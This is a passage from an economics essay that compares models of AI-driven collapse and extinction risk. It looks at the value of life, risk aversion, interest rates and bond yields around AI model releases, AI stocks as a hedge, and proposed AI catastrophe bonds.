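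One could also cap the possible losses. For climate change, Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage to consumption. No comparable physical limit is known for AI. Losses in a survivable collapse are capped because people need some minimum of consumption to live, but the value of avoiding the collapse depends heavily on that minimum. At γ = 4, eliminating a 10 percent chance of collapse is worth 31 percent of consumption if the loss is 64 percent, 58 percent if it is 80 percent and 78 percent if it is 90 percent.

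Millner found the case for changing the utility function more convincing. One simple change is to replace C in power utility with C + a, where a is a fixed positive amount. Utility then stays finite even at zero consumption, so total ruin can be extremely bad without being infinitely bad. If a is a tenth of today's consumption and γ is 4, eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is worth only about 0.05 percent of consumption. If a is a hundredth, it is worth 21 percent. Asset prices can't show which value of a is right, because no investor has priced losses that deep. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough, because Millner showed that total welfare can still have no lower limit when people differ in their aversion to risk. The most risk-averse people dominate the sum.

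Weitzman expected this difficulty. Any bound removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows well. The 2009 paper uses a floor on consumption, D, below which people die, and derives it from the value of a life, λ, measured as a multiple of consumption per person:

D = [1 + (γ−1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2 and λ = 100, a rough figure for one person's life, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption. At γ = 4 the same formula gives 15 percent, so under power utility a 90 percent loss would be worse than death. If λ is 1,000, the floor at γ = 4 drops to 7 percent, and the same loss is again better than death. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher than 100 when a whole civilization is at stake, but had no estimate of how much. Weitzman (2011) later emphasized the simple ideas behind the theorem more than its technical details.

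## Comparison with economic models of AI extinction risk

To value avoiding extinction, economists must specify how much better it is to be alive than dead. Rare-disaster models don't need to specify it. Adding a constant to everyone's utility changes how much a person loses by dying, but it doesn't change stock prices or what a society would pay to avoid a collapse that people survive, because those depend only on differences in utility between levels of consumption.

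### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually set this constant using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, the value is $10 million, the figure American regulators use.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones spreads $10 million over the roughly 40 years that a 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person was about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, is about six. With the more recent consumption figure of $56,000, v falls to about 4.5.

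*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that most estimates of v lie between 3 and 10, with an average of about 7. These estimates all come from small risks and may not hold for a catastrophe. Valuing every American life at the usual figure gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of American GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck conclude that such totals overstate what a society would pay to save very many lives.

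### Growth against extinction

The final version of *The A.I. Dilemma* appeared in 2024. In its simplest model, each year of running a powerful AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent and has a probability δ = 1 percent of killing everyone. With today's consumption set to 1 and the utility of death set to zero, Jones writes utility as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today. As people grow richer, v changes according to

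v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

or ū + log c if γ = 1. One more year of AI costs δ × v(c) in expected lives and gains g in consumption, both measured in years of consumption. The society should therefore stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10.

With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries an extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, the society stops after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2 percent.

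The one-in-three result is sensitive to δ. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, below today's v of 6, so the society should never start running the AI, even at γ = 1. People with different incomes would also disagree. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and would still want to run the AI when δ is 2 percent.

A second model treats extinction as a single gamble taken when a society adopts AI. If the society survives, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. The highest acceptable extinction risk is about 35 percent when γ is close to 1, 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3. Even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, the highest acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1 percent at γ = 2 and 2.6 percent at γ = 3.

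Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent at γ = 2 and 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a risk of death directly.

Under this result, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse. One reason given in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) is that people facing death can still take some comfort in the lives of their children, whereas extinction ends those too.

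### Spending to prevent extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the baseline, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. People care only about their own lives, each worth $10 million, and γ is 2.

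The model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones favours spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The baseline figure of 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, which adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP, is hard to reconcile with its own inputs. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 per person. Spending even one year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cost more than three times that.

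The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one. If the cost is multiplied by ten, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero, and 15.8 percent of GDP becomes the optimum for a 10 percent risk of extinction. The optimum for a 5 percent risk is 8.3 percent. For a 1 percent risk, it is about 3 percent if people also value one future generation as large as the present one, under Jones's assumptions about how well off that generation would be.

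The correction undermines the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies very large spending on selfish grounds alone. The case for such spending remains strong for anyone who accepts the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

### A planner who pays almost everything

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach more extreme conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30 percent. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

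They also calculate willingness to pay to remove the risk while keeping the boom. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At higher values of γ, the planner would give up nearly everything. These payments come out of consumption that grows by 30 percent a year, so after about seven years, people who gave up 87.5 percent would be consuming more than people do today.

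The low tolerance for risk has less to do with γ than with the value the model assigns to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption below which people die. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which for an average American would make it roughly a dollar a year. Being alive is then worth an enormous amount, and v is about 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. Repeating the calculation with Jones's v of 6 gives very different limits:

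| γ | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious in the last column, but by much less. Defending the 0.28 percent limit requires defending a value of life about 70 times the one regulators use, or giving some other reason to put extra weight on human survival.

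### The two roles of γ

Under power utility, the same γ determines how heavily lost consumption counts in disaster models and how much value becoming richer can add in the extinction models.

The next table shows both effects per year of life, in years of today's consumption. A year of life is worth 6 years of today's consumption.

| γ | Harm from losing half of consumption | Benefit of infinite consumption |
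|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | unlimited |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

At γ = 4, unlimited wealth is worth only a third of a year's consumption for each year of life, so almost no risk of death is worth taking for it. Losing half of one's consumption at this γ lowers utility seven times as much as gaining unlimited wealth raises it.

Asset prices are evidence only about the middle column, because sudden windfalls hardly affect the equity premium when γ is 3 or 4. A model with a much flatter or steeper utility function above today's consumption would fit stock returns about as well. The equity premium therefore cannot show that a society should refuse a boom that carries a 2 percent risk of extinction.

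Some evidence on people with above-average consumption points to a lower γ. In Jones's model, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life by γ + 1/v percent. With v = 6, someone who consumes twice as much as the average American would value their life about 17 times as highly if γ = 4, and 2.2 times as highly if γ = 1.

Actual differences are much smaller. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life* estimates that the value of a life rises by about 0.55 percent for each 1 percent of extra income in richer countries and by about 1 percent in poorer ones. Doubling income in a rich country would then raise the value of a life by less than half. Martin and Pindyck cite similar figures and Louis Kaplow's proof that such figures are inconsistent with a γ above 1.

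Studies of working hours and reported happiness also put γ near 1. A utility function that bends sharply below today's consumption and gently above it could therefore have a γ of 3 or 4 for losses and about 1 for gains. The estimates for a survivable collapse without a boom would stay the same, because they involve only consumption below today's level. But with γ = 1 for gains and δ at 1 percent, it is again optimal in Jones's model to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

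That is a reason for caution about the extinction models more than a reason to take the gamble, because no one has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 1 or below, the society would also accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for immediate infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

### When a collapse counts as worse than death

Once a model includes both a value of life and a γ, it also implies a loss of consumption so large that living with it is no better than being dead. Utility falls to zero when people keep only this share of today's consumption:

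[1 + (γ−1)v]^(−1/(γ−1))

This has the same form as Weitzman's floor on consumption, but with the value of a year of life instead of a whole life, because it compares a permanent fall in consumption with the loss of all remaining years. Martin and Pindyck use the same expression to convert deaths into equivalent losses of consumption. The permanent losses that count as equal to death are:

| γ | v = 4.5 | v = 6 | v = 7 |
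|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| 4 | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| 6.4 | 45% | 48% | 49% |

In the model with γ = 4 and v = 6, a permanent loss of more than 63 percent of consumption makes life worse than death. The worst collapses in Germany, Greece and Russia were all slightly deeper than that, but they were not permanent.

This is implausible. An average American who lost 63 percent of their consumption would still have about $21,000 a year. Martin and Pindyck themselves write that for most people, living on a quarter of normal consumption is far better than death. Their formula agrees at γ = 2, where death is equivalent to keeping an eighth of one's consumption, but at γ = 4 it puts death at 36 percent. (They print 42 percent, which does not match the formula.)

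One of the model's assumptions therefore has to change, and the assumption about permanence is the best place to start. Consumption in most of Europe recovered after the war, while death is permanent. Suppose someone with 40 years left loses 64 percent of their consumption for five years before recovering fully. At γ = 4, ignoring growth and discounting, the harm is equivalent to about 34 years' worth of consumption, compared with 240 for death. A five-year collapse would have to reduce consumption by about 81 percent to be as bad as death.

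Nakamura and colleagues' higher estimate of γ is also tenable once the model allows for recovery. At γ = 6.4, a permanent loss of 48 percent of consumption would be as bad as death, but halving consumption for five years and then returning to three quarters of normal would do only about a quarter as much harm.

This solution isn't available for an AI collapse with no recovery. One alternative is to raise the value of life, but at γ = 4 it would have to triple, to about $30 million, before a permanent loss of 74 percent, the largest in Barro and Jin's data, was better than death. Lowering γ to just under 3 has the same effect. A γ of that size is still within the range of estimates from disaster models, and lowering it is easier to justify than tripling the value of life, which economists have measured in many other ways.

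Even γ = 2 has absurd implications for the poorest countries. By Jones's figures, American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, so people there live on about 2 percent of American consumption. At γ = 2 and v = 6, the formula would count life on less than 14 percent of American consumption as worse than death. If everyone has the same utility function, only a γ close to 1 avoids this result.

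People who lose most of what they had may suffer more than people who never had it, as the habit models suggest. A high γ could then describe the pain of a fall in consumption without implying that poor people's lives are not worth living. But power utility does not distinguish between the two, so its results for very deep losses should not be taken literally.

A practical remedy is to cap the harm from a collapse at the harm from death. Under the earlier formula with γ = 4, avoiding a 10 percent chance of permanently losing 90 percent of consumption is worth 78.5 percent of consumption. With the cap and v = 6, avoiding the same risk is worth 29 percent.

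### Extinction and collapse at the same probability

The two kinds of catastrophe can be compared by putting death into the earlier one-off gamble. If extinction has probability π and there is no boom, willingness to pay to avoid it is

w = 1 − [1 + (γ−1)πv]^(−1/(γ−1))

or 1 − e^(−πv) at γ = 1. With v = 6, a society would permanently give up these shares of its consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of each outcome:

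| Outcome | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Permanent loss of 64% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Extinction | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

Higher risk aversion barely changes the price of avoiding extinction here, because the value of life comes from separate evidence, but it more than triples the price of avoiding a loss of half of consumption. The 6.0 percent in the second row exceeds the price of avoiding extinction because the collapse in that row is so severe that death would be preferable in the model.

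At γ = 1, avoiding extinction is worth about eight times as much as avoiding a halving of consumption, but at γ = 4 it is worth only about two and a half times as much. A society with γ = 4 would pay as much to avoid a 2.6 percent chance of the halving as to avoid a 1 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 1, the chance of the halving would have to be 8.7 percent for society to pay as much to avoid it as to avoid the same 1 percent chance of extinction.

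The gap also affects how much safety work must reduce risk to justify its cost. If the initial risk is 10 percent, permanently spending 1 percent of consumption on safety is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.15 percentage points. If the disaster would instead halve consumption, the same spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 points at γ = 4 and 1.5 points at γ = 1.

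These comparisons assume that the halving is permanent. If later generations recover, the harm from a collapse ends after some decades, while extinction also means that no later generations exist. The more weight a society gives to future generations, the more it should favour preventing extinction over preventing a collapse of the same probability.

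## What current asset prices say about AI risk

Economists can take the chance of a disaster from history and solve a disaster model for risk aversion (γ). They can also fix γ and solve for the chance of an AI collapse that would explain today's asset prices. Pindyck and Wang did something similar for catastrophes in general, but their stock return data ended in 2008, when few investors were thinking about AI.

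The equity premium alone is not enough to infer how likely investors think an AI collapse is. In Barro's model, a disaster risk adds p × b × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1] to the premium, where p is the yearly probability of the disaster, b is the fraction of output lost, and γ is relative risk aversion. A frequent shallow collapse can therefore raise the premium as much as a rare deep one. Suppose fear of an AI collapse raises the premium by a third of a percentage point. At γ = 4, investors might see a 2.4 percent yearly chance of a 15 percent loss, or a 0.045 percent yearly chance of a 50 percent loss. With Barro's baseline elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 2, a society would give up about 10 percent of its output every year to remove the risk of the shallow collapse, but only about 2 percent to remove the risk of the deep one.

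AI could also raise the premium without anyone fearing a collapse.

### Booms that may not come

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle totaled $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. The $2,452 billion that the five companies spend from 2024 to 2027 breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7, a rise that Wachter and Wachter treat as a single boom.

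They then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030. AI adds about 5 percent to American GDP by 2030 with no further booms, 20 percent with one, and 58 percent with two. After 2030, the chance of a boom is about 4 percent a year.

Wachter and Wachter derive the 4 percent probability of a boom from share prices. In May 2026 the dividend yield on large American stocks was about 1 percent. They add an assumed equity premium of 5 percent to a long-term real interest rate of 2.7 percent, which gives a required return of about 8 percent. To accept a 1 percent yield, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year, and a boom probability of 4 percent produces that growth. With an assumed premium of 3 percent, the same steps would give a probability of about 2.7 percent. The estimate of AI's prospects therefore depends on a premium that the model is later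 supposed to explain.

If a boom multiplies consumption by G, it adds roughly this much to the equity premium:

p × (G − 1) × [1 − G^(−γ)]

This is the disaster formula with G in place of 1 − b. Stocks pay far more than usual in a boom, but people are richer then, so extra money is worth less to them. With G = 1.93 and γ = 3, an extra unit of consumption is worth only about a seventh of its normal value. Investors therefore put less weight on gains in booms and demand a higher average return. At p = 4 percent, the formula implies a 3.2 percentage point increase in the premium. The exact calculation gives 3.1 points, which raises the premium from 0.39 to 3.53 percent.

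The safe rate rises much less, from 3.63 to 4.16 percent. Booms add about 3.7 percentage points to average growth, and because the model sets the intertemporal elasticity of substitution to 1, the average return on stocks rises by the same amount. Risk aversion determines how this increase is split between the safe rate and the premium. At γ = 1, slightly more than half goes to the safe rate. At γ = 3, only about half a point does, because people who expect to be richer want to save less but still want some savings in case the boom never comes.

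The AI risk in this calculation is therefore uncertainty about how large the gains will be, and AI never lowers consumption. The model includes disasters, but AI changes neither their probability (3.6 percent a year) nor their size (about 14 percent). Wachter and Wachter discuss the possibility that the investment is a bubble that ends in bankruptcies, but they leave it out of their estimates of returns.

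The increase of three points also applies only in the limit where AI has taken over the whole economy. If AI's share stays at its 2030 level, the premium at γ = 3 rises to between 0.42 and 1.00 percent. Even the starting value of 0.39 percent is far below the premium that stocks have earned, because disasters of 14 percent are too mild to produce one that large. The results show which way AI booms would push returns, but they are a poor guide to the size of the premium.

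### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates may be easier to interpret than stock prices. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, whether it brought prosperity or extinction. If it does arrive that soon, investors were badly wrong.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the theory. Without uncertainty, the real interest rate is

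r = ρ + θg

where g is consumption growth, ρ is the discount rate and 1/θ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives a rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 percent, since people who expect to be that rich have little reason to save. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 1 percent yearly chance that everyone dies adds about one percentage point to the rate.

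Earlier studies often found a weak link between growth and real interest rates, but most had to guess at expected inflation to calculate real rates. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when people expected faster growth.

The theory has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues discuss. Rates need not rise if people care mainly about consuming more than their neighbours, or if new products keep extra consumption as valuable as before. Greater uncertainty about future consumption lowers rates. Expectations about AI can therefore move the safe rate and the equity premium in several combinations:

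| What investors expect from AI | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, with certainty | rises | unchanged |
| Booms that may not come | rises somewhat | rises |
| A collapse that people survive | falls | rises |
| Extinction | rises | unchanged |

If investors expect a mixture of these, the effects on the safe rate may cancel.

The argument is also much weaker against a modest chance of transformative AI than against a near-certainty. Suppose a 30-year bond would normally pay 2 percent a year after inflation. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 30 percent for the last ten of those years, the rate would be nearly 12 percent. But if they thought the jump had a 10 percent chance, the rate would be only 2.3 percent. This is because a 10 percent chance of a boom can lower the bond's price by at most 10 percent, even if the boom would make its payment worthless.

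Here are the rates that the bond would pay in four cases. The first row uses θ = 1, and the rows for a collapse use power utility:

| What may happen before the bond pays | With a 10% chance | With a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of 30% growth | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Extinction | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumption permanently halves, γ = 1 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Consumption permanently halves, γ = 4 | −1.1% | −5.1% |

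At γ = 4, interest rates are far more sensitive to a survivable collapse than to extinction. A bond would still pay after a survivable collapse, when each unit of consumption would be worth sixteen times as much as without it, so there is no similar limit on how far the bond's price can rise.

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He took this as evidence that investors were not confidently expecting growth of 10 or 30 percent soon, but thought an expectation of 5 percent would be hard to detect. Part of the rise in the rate may also come from AI companies borrowing to build data centres.

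Interest rates could look fairly normal if investors had no fear of AI, or if they feared it considerably but also expected somewhat faster growth. The risk of a deep collapse should push the rate down, while faster expected growth pushes it up. Under power utility with γ = 4, each additional point of expected growth raises the rate by four points, so expecting growth to be only about 0.8 points a year faster would offset the effect of a 10 percent chance of consumption halving.

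### Bond yields around AI releases

Looking at changes over a few weeks avoids some of this difficulty, because most other influences on interest rates have less time to change. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

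Bond yields fell around these AI model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was larger than chance would easily explain, even after correcting for the many bonds they tested (p = 0.04). Within 30 days on either side, the corrected result was not significant (p = 0.13).

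They also separated good news about AI progress from bad. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a running forecast of when the first general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, and the corrected result for those releases holds for both windows. Dropping any one release makes little difference, but dropping some combinations of two or three removes the statistical significance.

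Chow and colleagues' basic argument implies that good news about AI should raise yields, not lower them. Andrews and Farboodi write that, in a standard model, yields could fall because investors expect slower consumption growth, are more uncertain about it, or think an extreme outcome is less likely. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters, since an investor would have no use for a bond's payment in either.

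With γ = 2, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that investors changed their minds that much, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

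Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for longer maturities, which in the model rules out a lower chance of extreme outcomes as the full explanation, though the evidence for the change is only marginally significant.

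Rare-disaster models suggest that yields may also have fallen because good news about AI capabilities made investors more afraid of a collapse they would survive. With Barro's historical disasters, γ = 4 and an elasticity of 1, an increase of 0.03 percentage points in the yearly chance of disaster would lower the safe rate by 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty about consumption explains little of the fall in yields, but their calculation assumes normally distributed shocks to log consumption, so it does not test for rare disasters.

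Other prices fit less well with the idea that investors became more afraid of a collapse. The gap between corporate and government borrowing costs narrowed slightly around the 17 releases that brought good news about AI progress, but greater fear should have widened it. The stock market as a whole moved about as much around the releases as around random dates, although hopes of higher profits could have hidden some fear.

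Bond yields could also fall if investors thought faster growth would make public debt easier to repay and the government less likely to default. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra points of growth a year would cut American debt over 30 years from about 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent, and that the lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in interest rates. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the AI releases.

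The remaining explanations depend on who benefits from AI. If the gains go mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income, their extra savings may push interest rates down. Rates may also fall if the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer while others get richer.

Two models by Caleb Maresca predict opposite effects of AI on interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much automated labour they control. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. In Maresca's later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

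### AI stocks as a hedge

In Chen's model, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by half but leaves ordinary households 25 percent poorer. AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the breakthrough and 32 percent after it, so their dividends rise by a factor of 3.2, while those of other companies rise by a factor of only 1.2. With relative risk aversion of γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth about three times as much to the poorer households as before. Because AI stocks pay most when these households most need the money, the households are willing to pay a high price for them.

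If the breakthrough has a 1 percent chance each year, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times. At 0.1 percent, the two ratios are almost the same (10.4 and 9.8). Extinction risk narrows the gap because investors can't benefit from a hedge if they don't survive. At the 1 percent probability, if a fifth of breakthroughs caused extinction, AI stocks would sell for 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5.

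The hedge is only partial because markets are incomplete, meaning people can't trade every asset they would need to protect themselves. Founders and early investors hold much of the AI capital privately, and some of the companies that will profit most may not exist yet. If households could buy a share of all this capital, they would gain from the breakthrough too, and most of the extra value of listed AI stocks would disappear.

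This makes prices harder to interpret in two ways. In Chen's model, AI stocks rise as investors become more afraid of losing their livelihoods, so a high price, which normally suggests optimism about AI, may instead reflect fear. Prices also reflect the consumption of the people who trade, not average consumption across the country. If these people fear losing a quarter of their consumption, safe bonds become more valuable and interest rates fall, whether they expect the economy to collapse or others to take the gains. An economist who assumed a representative agent could therefore mistake fear of displacement for fear of a collapse in total output.

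The evidence for the hedging motive is still thin. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that gap comes from faster earnings growth, and both indexes contain AI companies. The model also has a familiar problem with power utility. If a breakthrough multiplied output by ten but halved ordinary households' consumption, those households would want the hedge so much that no finite price for AI stocks would balance supply and demand.

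### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

The price of a contract that paid out only after an AI disaster would be more direct evidence of AI risk. Nobody could collect after extinction, so a selfish buyer would pay nothing for a contract that covered only extinction, however likely it was. Survivors of a collapse could collect if the seller was still solvent and courts still enforced contracts.

Investors already seem to price some narrower AI risks. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares American companies outside the technology industry by their ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the shares of poorly rated companies did 4 percentage points worse over two weeks than those of highly rated ones, after adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Options that insure against a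 large fall in the share price also became relatively more expensive for the poorly rated companies. But these prices reflect risks to single firms, such as data breaches and lawsuits, and investors can avoid much of that risk by holding many companies.

Ordinary insurers struggle to cover larger AI risks because they have no record of past losses and one event could bankrupt them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) therefore proposes AI catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes, earthquakes and some cyberattacks. Investors put money into a separate fund, which keeps it in safe assets, and receive a high yearly payment. If a specified disaster happens, the fund uses their money to cover the damage. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

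Under the proposal, AI developers would pay for the cover, and those with better safety practices would pay less. The contract would have to define the disaster precisely. A court award would be an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring resources beyond a set limit without permission, would be faster, but it would have to reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bonds could also pay once total AI losses across the industry passed a threshold, though each developer would then bear less of the cost of its own failures.

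The proposal assumes that the fund has an expected loss of 2 percent a year and that investors receive 10 to 14 percent of the fund a year, five to seven times the expected loss. Existing catastrophe bonds usually pay a smaller multiple, but investors ask for more when they don't understand a risk well. An AI disaster would also probably lower the price of AI stocks, so investors who also own those stocks would lose money on both at once.

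Even an active market in these bonds would not directly reveal the chance of an AI collapse, because the payments investors demand also depend on how much compensation they want for bearing the risk. A yearly payment of 12 percent could mean that investors expect to lose 2 percent a year and demand six times as much, or that they expect to lose 6 percent and demand twice as much. In a disaster model, this multiple is (1−b)^(−γ), where b is the fractional fall in consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. At γ = 4, a multiple of five to seven would be consistent with bonds that failed only when consumption had fallen by 33 to 39 percent.

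The proposed bonds are far too small to insure against an AI-driven economic collapse. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 to $500 million, which is less than 15 minutes of American consumer spending. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3 and $5 billion within years, which would still be less than three hours of that spending. The bonds could help compensate victims of a serious accident, and their prices would give some information about how likely investors thought such accidents were.

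Larger funds could protect one country or industry if investors elsewhere could absorb the loss. In a worldwide collapse, a payment to one group of survivors would have to come out of the already reduced consumption of others. Insurance could spread that loss more evenly, but it could reduce the loss only if it also gave developers a reason to be more careful.
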